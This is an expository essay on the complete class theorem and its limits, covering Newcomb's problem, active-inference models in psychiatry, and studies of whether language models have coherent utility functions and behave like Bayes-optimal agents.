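Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so it dominates one-boxing and every coin toss between the two. It is also optimal for every prior over these two states.

Yet one-boxers average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxers average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. No single prior over full and empty gives both figures, because the probability of "full" must be 99% for one-boxing and 1% for two-boxing. The theorem uses the same prior for every policy, so one-boxers reject this description of the states.

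A state can instead specify how the predictor would respond to each policy. The state and the policy together then determine what is in the box.

| Policy | Fills only for one-boxers | Fills only for two-boxers | Always fills | Never fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is now undominated because it is better in the first column. Two-boxing is also undominated. A prior of 99% on the first column and 1% on the second gives the averages of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. A prior of 98% on the first column and 1% on each of the last two gives the same averages.

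If only the first two columns are possible, one-boxing is optimal when the first has a probability of at least 50.05%. Nozick reports, in a letter that makes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), that many readers of *Scientific American* reached the same cutoff. Of the first 148 letters to the magazine, 89 were for taking one box and 37 were for taking both. If the predictor is instead either accurate or ignores the agent, one-boxing is optimal when the probability that it is accurate is more than 0.1%.

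### Two meanings of independence

The theorem applies to both tables, and it rules out one-boxing in the first but not in the second. It doesn't determine which table is right, because the list of states is one of its inputs. Requiring the states to be independent of the choice doesn't settle the matter either, because "independent" has two meanings. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that *evidential decision theory* requires states whose probabilities don't change with the choice, while *causal decision theory* requires states that the choice doesn't causally influence. Both theories then use the same formula for expected utility.

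"Full" and "empty" are causally independent of the choice, because the money is already in the box or it isn't. They are not probabilistically independent of it, since an agent who one-boxes has good reason to expect a full box. Whether the prediction is correct is probabilistically independent of the choice, since it is 99% likely to be correct whatever the agent does. But it depends causally on the choice, because once the prediction has been made, switching options would make a correct prediction wrong.

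Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give the usual causal argument that the opaque box either contains the million or doesn't, and "either way, I would make more money if I took both boxes". They point out that both camps can use such dominance arguments only when the states are, in some sense, independent of the choice. Suppose an extortionist credibly offers to spare a moviegoer's windshield for $10. If the states are "broken windshield" and "intact windshield", refusing dominates paying, because in either state she is $10 better off not having paid. But paying is much better, because if she refuses, her windshield will be broken and a new one costs $1,000.

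Nozick considered allowing dominance arguments only when the states are probabilistically independent of the actions, but he gives a counterexample to this restriction. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a hereditary disease that strikes people in their mid-thirties, and the gene responsible also produces scholarly inclinations. The man would be happier as an academic than as a baseball player whether or not he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because that would be evidence that he lacks the gene, since his choice cannot change who his father is. An evidential theorist can reply that the man's preference for academic life is already as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it would be, so the choice gives him no further evidence.

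The main argument for evidential decision theory is that acts that conform to it may be known in advance to have the better return in such problems (Ahmed and Price 2011, *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*). Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, gives the two-boxers' standard response that one-boxers do end up richer, but not because they choose better. On the causal view, one-boxers usually face a full box and then leave $1,000 behind. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other. He also describes a decision in several steps where evidential theory predictably does worse.

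The causal side also depends on how one reads a conditional. If an agent took both boxes and found the opaque one empty, causal theorists say it would still have been empty if she had taken only that one. *Two-boxing is irrational* observes that ordinary English sometimes allows a reading on which it would have been full. Similarly, we might truly say that if somebody obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper grants that causal theorists can stipulate the reading they need.

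Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but think that even causal dominance can mislead. In their example, an envelope contains $40 and two boxes, A and B, contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take A, the $100 is in B, and if it predicted B, the $100 is in A. If it predicted the envelope, each box has $50. They say she should take the envelope, because whichever box she takes will probably be empty. But causal decision theory treats the contents as fixed, so the expected values of the two boxes always add up to $100, and at least one is $50 or more, which is higher than the envelope's $40.

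This resembles Demski's example with three actions, where a coin toss dominated the cautious action. Here a fair coin toss between A and B is worth $50 whatever A and B contain, which is more than the envelope is worth. But if the predictor can foresee the result, the agent gets nothing. So whether randomising helps depends on how the predictor responds to it.

### When mixing policies does not average their payoffs

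Suppose the predictor can read the probability p that the agent will one-box, but can't foresee how the agent's coin will land. Bell and colleagues think this is realistic for AI systems, which can act at least pseudo-randomly even when a predictor can read the odds from their source code. The payoffs then depend on how the predictor uses p.

| When the predictor fills the opaque box | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 |
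|---|---|---|---|
| With probability p | $1,000 | $500,500 | $1,000,000 |
| Whenever p is at least 1/2 | $1,000 | $1,000,500 | $1,000,000 |
| Only if two simulations of the agent both one-box | $1,000 | $250,500 | $1,000,000 |
| Only if p is 1 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000,000 |

In the first row, the payoff at p = 1/2 is the average of the payoffs at 0 and 1, as Wald's proof requires. In the second row, an agent who tosses a fair coin is certain to get the million and has an even chance of the extra $1,000, so her expected payoff is $1,000,500, half a million more than the average. The last row uses Nozick's own rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, so her expected payoff is half a million less than the average.

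The region of achievable payoffs may therefore no longer be convex, though the theorem's conclusion may still hold. If the agent is sure she faces the predictor in the second row, p = 1/2 is the best policy. If the predictor instead required p to be above 1/2, there would be no best policy and every policy would be dominated, because for any p above 1/2, a slightly smaller p still above 1/2 earns slightly more.

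The conclusion itself fails when there are two possible predictors that each run two simulations of the agent, with a fresh coin toss in each. One fills the box only if both simulations one-box, and the other only if both two-box. An agent with p = 1/2 expects $250,500 from either. No other p dominates this, because raising p lowers the payoff from the second predictor and lowering p lowers the payoff from the first. But always one-boxing pays $1,000,000 with the first predictor and nothing with the second, while always two-boxing pays $1,000 with the first and $1,001,000 with the second. Under any prior, at least one of these two policies has an expected payoff of $500,500 or more. So p = 1/2 is undominated but not optimal for any prior, as in the case of the agent who had to go left twice or right twice without a record.

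The expected payoff can be nonlinear in p even if the predictor's response is linear in p. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects the man to be. If the man stays with probability p and Death waits in Damascus with probability p, the man survives with probability 2p(1 − p), which is zero if he always makes the same choice and 50% if he tosses a fair coin. With such a predictor, the expected payoff in Newcomb's problem is linear in p, because taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque one contains.

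Bell and colleagues also study an agent that learns by estimating the reward from each action and increasingly takes the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. With the predictor in the first row, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing for any given p, so the agent can settle only on always two-boxing, the worst policy available. The proof requires the agent's estimates to become accurate, so more data would not change this result.

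### Garrabrant's limit on probability

Garrabrant (2018), in *Bayesian probability is for things that are space like*, questions whether an agent should have probabilities for things it influences. He pictures the world as a network of facts joined by arrows, where the agent is one of the facts. Facts with a path of arrows to the agent are in its past, and it observes them. It controls the facts in its future, which are those it has a path to. He calls the rest "space-like separated" from the agent, a term from physics for events too far apart to affect each other.

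In Garrabrant's account of the dominance argument for probabilities, a forecaster who doesn't use them could switch to forecasts that are better in every world. But the argument assumes that the facts stay the same when the forecasts change, so it gives no reason to assign probabilities to facts the forecaster controls.

His example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." Suppose we score the forecast by squared error. A forecast of 30% makes the sentence true and loses 0.49, and a forecast of 80% makes it false and loses 0.64. A forecast of exactly 50% has the smallest possible loss, 0.25. The forecaster can work out that the sentence is false at 50%, but moving to 0% would make it true and raise the loss to 1. So the forecast that minimizes the loss doesn't express how likely the forecaster thinks the sentence is.

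One commenter objected that most of the future, such as the date when the Sun will engulf the Earth, doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs. But by Garrabrant's definition that date isn't in the agent's future, because the agent can't influence it. The commenter's stronger example was a coin that has landed under somebody's hand. The result is in the past, yet an observer still needs a probability for it. Garrabrant had proposed splitting such facts into an observed part and an unobserved part, but he conceded that this can't always be done cleanly.

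Garrabrant's ordering is logical rather than physical. Facts are space-like separated from the agent's output if one could work them out either before or after it, because neither affects the other. An accurate predictor has to work out what the agent will do before it can fill the box, so by this definition the contents are in the agent's future even though the money is already there. The predictor's way of responding can be space-like separated from the agent's output. His view therefore supports the second table, but a causal theorist would draw the arrows differently.

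### Comparing whole policies across worlds

Much of the disagreement disappears if the agent chooses early enough. A causal theorist who can commit to a policy before the predictor examines her will commit to one-boxing, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that this depends on how the prediction is made. If the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, causal theory would recommend two-boxing at any later time. In the theorem, the agent chooses a whole policy once, at an unspecified time.

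Cooper and colleagues also study how causal theorists could favour one-boxing after the prediction. An agent who can't rule out being a simulation run by the predictor is, like the absent-minded driver, unsure where she is. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more to her than two-boxing, because in the simulation her choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can support the policies that were best in advance if the predictor's response changes smoothly with p. In some problems where the response jumps suddenly, no reasonable theory of such beliefs always supports those policies. Their positive results therefore do not cover a predictor that fills the box whenever p is at least 1/2, since its response jumps at 1/2.

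*Updateless decision theory* tells the agent to follow whichever policy looked best before any observation. Suppose a fair coin has landed tails and a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it would have paid her $10,000 if it expected her to pay on tails. Before the toss, the expected value of paying is $4,950, and that of refusing is zero. Neither policy dominates the other. But an agent who sees tails, updates and considers only what can still happen will refuse. When the inspector updated her prior and worked out her next step afresh, she arrived at her original plan. Here, updating can lead the agent away from her original plan because the payoff on heads depends on what she would do on tails.

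In the comments on *Complete Class*, the user cousin_it proposes giving the agent no probabilities, only utilities for "combined outcomes". A combined outcome lists what happens in every possible world. In the coin problem, the combined outcome of paying is "gain $10,000 on heads, lose $100 on tails". The agent ranks such lists directly.

Dominance can still apply after this change, since an agent can prefer a list that is better in one world and worse in none. But the agent need not rank lists by averaging across worlds. If it ranked them by their worst entry, it would refuse to pay the $100, and it would use no probability for heads. Even comparing lists world by world becomes doubtful if the agent's values for one world depend on what happens in another, which Demski calls the "nosy neighbors" problem. He gives the example of an agent with vegetarian values that cares how much meat people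 eat even in worlds where eating meat is right.

Demski replies that the justification is still a Pareto argument, whether one speaks of probabilities, how much the agent cares about each world, or just utilities. Garrabrant claims that such arguments don't apply once the agent properly accounts for what it controls. Demski isn't sure this claim makes sense, but he takes the question to be whether the complete class theorem can work in a logical setting with self-referential sentences. According to cousin_it, the difficulty may lie in the logic itself, because ordinary arithmetic already "updates" when it proves a sentence. An updateless agent might therefore need a different logic, but cousin_it has no idea what that would look like.

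### What a repaired theorem would need

To cover predicted choices, the theorem would need states that specify how the environment responds to each policy, with some limit on the possible responses. Without a limit, for every policy there is a possible predictor that fills the box only if it predicts that policy, so no policy dominates another. The same is true when the possible environments include ones built to reward a single policy.

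It would also need a substitute for averaging. One option is a coin that the agent tosses before the prediction and whose result the predictor sees. If the coin decides between always one-boxing and always two-boxing, the agent receives an average of $500,500 from the predictor that fills the box whenever p is at least 1/2. Wald's proof then works for finitely many policies and responses. Another option is to require that, in every state, mixing two policies is at least as good as the average of their payoffs, as in Death in Damascus. Adding imaginary inferior policies then makes the region convex without changing which policies are undominated. Neither option helps the agent with two simulations and fresh coins, for whom the theorem's conclusion is false.

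Even with both changes, the theorem would compare policies as evaluated before the prediction is made. A causal decision theorist already facing the boxes would need a separate reason to care about that comparison.

Nobody appears to have published a complete class theorem that covers policy-dependent states in general. The closest work is in *infra-Bayesianism*, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expectation. *Belief functions and decision theory* describes how to turn a policy-dependent problem into a family of fixed environments, each with one policy written into it. An agent that departs from that policy receives infinite reward, and an imaginary adversary chooses the environment worst for the agent.

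For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one environment has "one-box" written into it and a full box, and the other has "two-box" and an empty box. If the agent one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000 in the first environment and an infinite reward in the second, so the adversary picks the first. If it two-boxes, the adversary picks the second, where the agent gets $1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes. But the infinite rewards violate the theorem's requirement of finite losses, and the agent considers the worst case instead of averaging over a prior.

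*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for this approach to come close to the best decision. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent of this type for simple Newcomb-like problems. A complete class theorem would instead have to show that every undominated policy is optimal under some beliefs.

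## Patients and the brain: explaining any behaviour with a prior

Neuroscientists also cite the complete class theorem to argue that a patient's strange choices may be the right ones for someone with unusual beliefs. Much of this work comes from Karl Friston and his colleagues, who developed a theory called *active inference*. In this theory, the brain has a *generative model*, which consists of a prior over the hidden causes of its sensations and a *likelihood*, the chance of each sensation given each cause. Perceiving means updating beliefs about the causes, and acting means bringing about the sensations the model predicts.

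Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) apply the theory to addiction in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*. They write that complete class theorems suggest that "any behaviour which can be described by a loss function" is Bayes-optimal under some prior beliefs. They argue that researchers can therefore always describe faulty reasoning as sound reasoning from unusual priors. An addicted person, for example, might update beliefs as well as anybody else but start from a poor model of the world.

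### Estimating a patient's beliefs

The research method assumes that a person's choices are optimal and looks for the beliefs that would make them so. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) demonstrates it on simulated data. Researchers first write down a model of the task, including what a participant can see and do, and run it to check that it produces sensible behaviour. They then fit the model to each participant's choices to estimate that person's priors, and compare the estimates for patients and healthy people. As a check, they can leave one participant out and try to predict that person's group from the rest.

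The example is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue at the bottom that shows which arm to enter. The model represents what the agent wants as what it expects, with no separate term for preferences. An agent that wants the reward believes that a reward is about 55 times as likely as a neutral outcome, and acts to make that belief true.

In the addiction paper's gambling task, a participant is offered between 9 and 35 pence and can accept it or wait for an offer of 80 pence. With each turn, the higher offer becomes less likely to arrive and the first offer more likely to disappear. In an earlier brain-imaging experiment, the researchers estimated three numbers for each participant: the expected risk of losing the offer, the sensitivity to differences in money, and the *precision*, or confidence that a chosen plan will succeed. Participants with higher precision waited longer.

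Schwartenbeck and colleagues then simulated 256 games at each of several settings. Low precision led to early and erratic acceptance, which resembles impulsiveness. Underestimating the risk of losing the offer led to waiting too long, which resembles a gambler's overconfidence. They suggest that addicted people have both traits. Overestimating the risk also led to early acceptance, which they suggest might fit obsessive-compulsive disorder. Similar behaviour could therefore have different causes in addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. These are hypotheses, because no patients took part.

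### Feeling one's own heartbeat

Several theories hold that people with psychiatric disorders rely too much on prior beliefs about their bodies, too little on bodily signals, or both. Smith, Kuplicki and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Bayesian computational model reveals a failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates* by asking people to press a key whenever they felt their heart beat. The participants were 52 healthy people, 69 people with depression, 15 with anxiety, 153 with both, 131 with substance use disorders and 14 with eating disorders.

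Participants did the task for a minute under each of three sets of instructions. Under the first, they could guess. Under the second, they could tap only when they felt a heartbeat. Under the third, they still couldn't guess, but they also took a deep breath and held it for as long as they could bear, to make the heartbeat easier to feel.

The model divides the time between two beats into halves and counts a tap in the first half as a response to the beat just before it. For each person and condition, the researchers estimated a prior probability of a heartbeat and the reliability of the bodily signal, which affect the taps differently. If the prior is 50% and the reliability 70%, the model predicts taps in 70% of the halves after a beat and 30% of those before one. Lowering the prior to 20% reduces these rates to about 37% and 10%. Lowering the reliability to 50% instead makes the two rates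 equal, so the taps no longer depend on when the heart beats.

During the breath-hold, healthy people gave the signal more weight than the patient groups did. The patients' estimated weights did not rise from their resting levels. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that the groups differed in their priors. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, a paper on software for fitting such models, notes that researchers usually look for differences in prior beliefs between patient groups. In this study, the difference was in the likelihood. We cannot tell from these estimates whether the patients' brains discounted the signal or their bodies sent a weaker one, because either would produce the same taps.

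The model updates beliefs in a Bayesian way, but it doesn't choose the action with the lowest expected loss. In the model, somebody who is 70% sure of a heartbeat taps 70% of the time. If a false tap is as bad as a missed beat, this policy is wrong 42% of the time, while always tapping in that situation would be wrong 30% of the time. The study's result therefore doesn't depend on the complete class theorem, which concerns policies that minimise expected loss.

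### How the claim outgrew the theorem

Earlier papers by the same group stay closer to Wald. In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) apply the theorem to "any admissible decision rule", which they say is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function. In *Observing the Observer (I)*, Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) begin with "any admissible decision rule", move to "any given policy" and end with "any observed behaviour", though they let both the prior and the loss vary throughout.

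Later versions of the claim are stronger. Parr, Rees and Friston (2018), in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, write that there is always a prior that "renders an observed behavior Bayes optimal". Friston's review *Computational psychiatry* makes the claim for "any pair of behaviours and reward functions", so only the priors are left to adjust. In psychotherapy, *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* takes the theorem to suggest that pathological behaviour "makes sense" once one knows the belief behind it. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* restores the word "admissible" and uses the theorem to interpret certain cost-minimising neural networks as performing Bayesian inference.

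Without that word, the claim is false when the loss and the relation between states and observations are fixed. For example, no prior over safe and faulty machines makes it optimal for the inspector to do the opposite of what the test indicates.

In the four-state version of her problem, she was optimal because she could believe that the test is usually wrong. Active inference researchers often count such a belief as a prior. Parr and colleagues, for instance, treat damage to the connection between two brain regions as an abnormal prior belief about the likelihood. Similarly, in the heartbeat model, a person who taps mostly in the half before each beat gets a reliability below 50%, as if the signal meant the opposite of what it does. Smith and colleagues interpret this as anticipating the next beat and count it as tracking the heart.

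Some behaviour can't be made optimal just by choosing the likelihood. The inspector who buys a second test and ignores the result would do better not to buy it, however accurate she thinks it is. To make her optimal, an observer must either change the loss, perhaps by supposing that she enjoys testing, or give her beliefs about how testing affects the machine. The second option resembles the dogmatic priors for AIXI, which attached a disaster to every policy except the one they were meant to make optimal.

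If the loss can be chosen freely, though, the claim needs no theorem, because assigning a loss of 0 to whatever the person did and 1 to everything else makes the behaviour optimal under every prior. Friston and colleagues make a similar complaint about theories of reward in which behaviour maximises value and value is defined as whatever behaviour maximises. They hope to avoid this circularity by explaining how priors arise through learning and natural selection. That would make the priors informative, but the information would come from those explanations.

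### Wanting and expecting

An observer who doesn't know the loss can't work out the prior, even for an undominated policy. Suppose three people do the heartbeat task and each minimises expected loss. They feel the same sensations and agree on how likely each sensation is with and without a heartbeat.

| Person | Prior for a heartbeat | Loss from missing a beat | Loss from a false tap | Prior × loss if there is a beat | Prior × loss if there is none |
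|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no leaning | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubts there is a beat but hates missing one | 20% | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expects a beat but hates false taps | 80% | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

All three tap exactly when the sensation is more likely with a heartbeat than without one. The prior affects the choice only through the ratio of two products, each being the prior probability of a state times the loss in that state. Under these conditions, no amount of tapping would show which person expects beats and which one fears missing them.

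An experimenter could learn more by adding fines. A fine of 1 for each missed beat doubles the first product for the first and third people, but raises it by only a quarter for the second, whose loss was already 4. A fine of 1 for each false tap distinguishes the third person in the same way. This works only if the fine adds to the existing losses in known units. Doubling the existing losses would not help, because it would double the product for everybody.

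The ban on guessing shows how easily a prior and a loss can be confused in practice. The ban seems to make a false tap worse, which would change the loss, but the heartbeat model has no loss to adjust. Smith and colleagues instead describe the instruction as altering prior beliefs associated with confidence thresholds. A drop in the fitted prior under this instruction therefore need not mean that people expected fewer heartbeats.

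Daunizeau and colleagues call the general problem *ill-posed*, because many pairs of prior and loss explain the same behaviour. They narrow it by assuming a particular form for each and estimating a few parameters. In their example, a person estimates the average of a noisy signal from as few samples as possible. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, the person expects an average of zero, and the loss is the squared error plus a penalty for each sample. A person whose prior counts for as much as one sample, with a penalty of 0.01 per sample, will take nine samples, and so will a person whose prior counts for as much as three, with a penalty of about 0.007.

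An experimenter can tell the two people apart by their estimates, because the stronger prior pulls the estimate further towards zero. If the nine samples average 20, the first person answers 18 and the second 15. If the samples average 0.4, the answers are 0.36 and 0.30, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Daunizeau and colleagues therefore recommend strong signals for such an experiment.

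Another approach is to measure something that reflects a belief more directly. *Counteracting uncertainty*, a study of anxiety, infers where people expect a release to happen from where they look just before it. Brain damage can also help. For visual neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space, Parr and colleagues list three kinds of abnormal prior and link each to damage in a different place.

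Friston and colleagues propose to settle the matter by writing costs as priors. *Decision, Inference, and Information* gives a formula for this, in which an outcome's probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the loss grows. If there are two outcomes with equal priors, and the loss from the second makes its factor a quarter of the first's, their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The probabilities are the same if the losses are equal and the priors are 80% and 20%.

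This produces a single description by no longer separating what a person wants from what they expect. The difference can matter to a clinician. A gambler who overestimates the odds might stop after seeing the true ones, but one who already knows them and loves winning has no reason to.

### Just-so stories and tests

In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis published a critique called *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*. Friston's review acknowledges that one could read the complete class theorem as a licence to tell such stories about choices, but says the theorem has a more practical meaning: a patient's priors can fully characterise her. But if different pairs of prior and loss fit her choices, her priors fully characterise her only after somebody has fixed the loss or included it among them.

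Another criticism comes from within the field. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* describes an "embarrassment of Bayesian riches". Researchers can explain any behaviour with some prior and utility function, so they struggle to tell an abnormal belief from broken inference. According to the paper, some behaviour is undoubtedly due to broken inference, with drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely examples. If researchers can always find a prior that explains such a patient's behaviour, finding one is no evidence that the patient's inference is intact.

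Daunizeau and colleagues concede that experiments might never refute the hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian, but argue that experiments can still compare specific models, including non-Bayesian ones such as a rule that minimises the worst-case loss. The comparison uses *model evidence*, the probability a model gave to the data, averaged over the parameter values it allowed in advance. A model that allows everything scores badly. If it treats all 1,024 possible sequences of ten yes-or-no choices as equally likely, it gives the observed sequence a probability of about 0.001. A model that predicts each choice with 80% confidence gives the sequence a probability of 0.107 if all ten predictions are right, but only about 0.0001 if five are right, which is lower than the first model's.

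Defenders can therefore treat active inference as a language for writing models, each of which succeeds or fails on its own. Parr and colleagues value it partly as a "common currency", because researchers can rewrite other theories in terms of priors and compare patients on the same scale. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, for example, directly tests two models by fitting them to people's choices, one based on expected utility and the other on staying close to preferred outcomes, and penalizes each extra free parameter.

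How much such tests show depends on the rival models and the tasks. *Writing Increases Precision-Weighted Inference of Conceptual Organization* reports that its active inference model beat a linear model, but notes that the result holds only relative to the linear model. According to *Active inference and the two-step task*, active inference can behave much like ordinary reward-maximising learning when there is little incentive to gather information, especially in simple tasks. The same paper cites studies in which fitted parameters were correlated over time and might predict later symptoms. Because such predictions can fail, their success would be better evidence for a model than its fit to choices already made. Success would support the model's particular priors, likelihood and loss, but if the predictions failed, researchers could still write another model in the same terms.

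## Language-model agents: which assumptions hold in training and in use

An AI system's choices look easier to explain than a patient's. Its developers choose a loss, at least for training, whereas researchers have to guess what a patient was trying to minimise.

A *language model* is a program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text and writes by sampling from them. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a command, and other software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, or *weights*, but they usually leave them fixed once people use the system. An assumption of the complete class theorem can therefore hold in training and fail in use.

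### What the agent minimises

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, with a logarithmic loss. It then goes through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both stages improve the average of a number that somebody defined. Nobody normally scores the model in use, so researchers have to look for a fixed loss in its behaviour.

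Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim to have found something close to a utility function in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, with some random variation around its average. For example, if the difference between two utilities averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 1, the model is predicted to choose the outcome with the higher average utility 84% of the time.

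The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle of preferences, compared with the 25% expected if the preference within each pair were fixed at random. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

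These regularities are impressive, but a format that allows only "A" or "B" as an answer can't record a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, yet an agent like Thornley's could choose the same option every time it faced a given gap, and its answers would look just as decisive.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the fitted utilities more strictly by changing the outcomes slightly. They took 100 statements of the same kind and had a language model write seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with the same 30 outside statements. If a tested model has a utility function, a better version should never win less often than a worse one. On average, 59.5% of the seven-point curves passed this test. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a model trained only on text prediction,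 and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Larger models did not consistently pass on more curves. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed on 25.3% of curves, the middle one on 54.1% and the largest on 41.3%. Reasoning before answering raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

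The test is harsh because one dip anywhere in the seven points fails a curve, even if it rises overall, as most did. A flat curve passes, however, and Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, so its high score may partly reflect choices that hardly responded to the changes. The results rule out an exact utility function over these statements, but not an approximate one.

According to Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, random error around a single ranking cannot explain the inconsistencies they observed. Across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of several rankings often fitted better. To see how a mixture can produce cycles, suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time:

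| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

It then chooses A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Each ranking is consistent. The model can avoid dominated behaviour if it keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, but a money pump might work on it if it draws a new one at every step. The fit alone doesn't show which of these happens during a long task.

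A ranking might also determine how a model answers questions about outcomes without affecting anything else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

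Work written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. Text written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could have written better. What the prize would fund did affect their writing in one case, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached. The models' ranking of outcomes therefore predicted their choices between outcomes, but it did not act as a loss that they tried to reduce when writing.

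In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models had to carry out the task they picked, which made their choices more consequential. Twenty models from ten providers had similar preferences, and they chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This is better evidence of a preference that affects behaviour, but it concerns which tasks a model takes on, not how it weighs errors within them.

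An agent that works for somebody may also have to estimate that person's loss. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to quantify a person's preferences. Somebody who would pay $30 for a mug and $50 for a lamp should be indifferent between keeping the lamp and trading it for the mug plus $20. The paper found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. An agent that relies on such judgments may therefore act on one loss when it prices items and another when it considers a trade.

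### Beliefs that come from averaging

Training can produce Bayesian behaviour for reasons that do not involve dominance. Suppose we train a network with memory to forecast the next toss of a coin from the previous tosses, minimising squared error. Half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time. The network's input does not identify the coin.

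Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 begin with heads, 400 from the first coin and 100 from the second. The next toss is heads in about 320 + 20 = 340 of those 500. The network has to give the same forecast in all 500 cases, and forecasting heads at 68% gives the lowest average loss. A Bayesian who starts by thinking the coins equally likely gets the same number. After one head, she gives the first coin a probability of 80%, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

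The two agree because the average training loss is an average risk, in which each coin's share of the training data is its prior probability. A policy that minimises this average is Bayes-optimal by definition. The complete class theorem starts from an undominated policy and supplies a prior that may have been unknown until then. Here the training data contain the prior, so an observer can use it to predict behaviour. If nine sequences in ten came from the first coin, the best forecast after one head would be 78%.

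Work from 2019 made this argument for *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on prediction tasks and on choices between slot machines. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, meaning that one could approximately simulate the other. The paper also showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of the training process, so further training does not change it.

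The result depends on training the agent to maximise average reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and obtained agents that also respond to how much the reward varies, or that act differently in situations they recognise as unfamiliar. A developer who wants something other than the highest average reward can therefore train an agent that is not Bayes-optimal for it.

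The result also covers only situations like those in training. Suppose the network trained on the 80% coin and the 20% coin is now given tosses of a fair one. Whenever heads is two ahead, it forecasts heads at about 76%, and whenever tails is two ahead, it forecasts heads at about 24%. It will never settle on 50%, however many tosses it is given, because fair coins had a prior probability of zero in its training.

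Text prediction resembles a much larger version of the coin exercise, with sources of text in place of coins. This gives some reason to expect a language model to update roughly as a Bayesian would on text like its training data. Reinforcement learning also averages over tasks, so a perfectly trained agent would be Bayes-optimal for that mix of tasks and way of scoring them. But real training may stop short of the best policy, and a score for completing tasks needn't reward the model for stating accurate probabilities.

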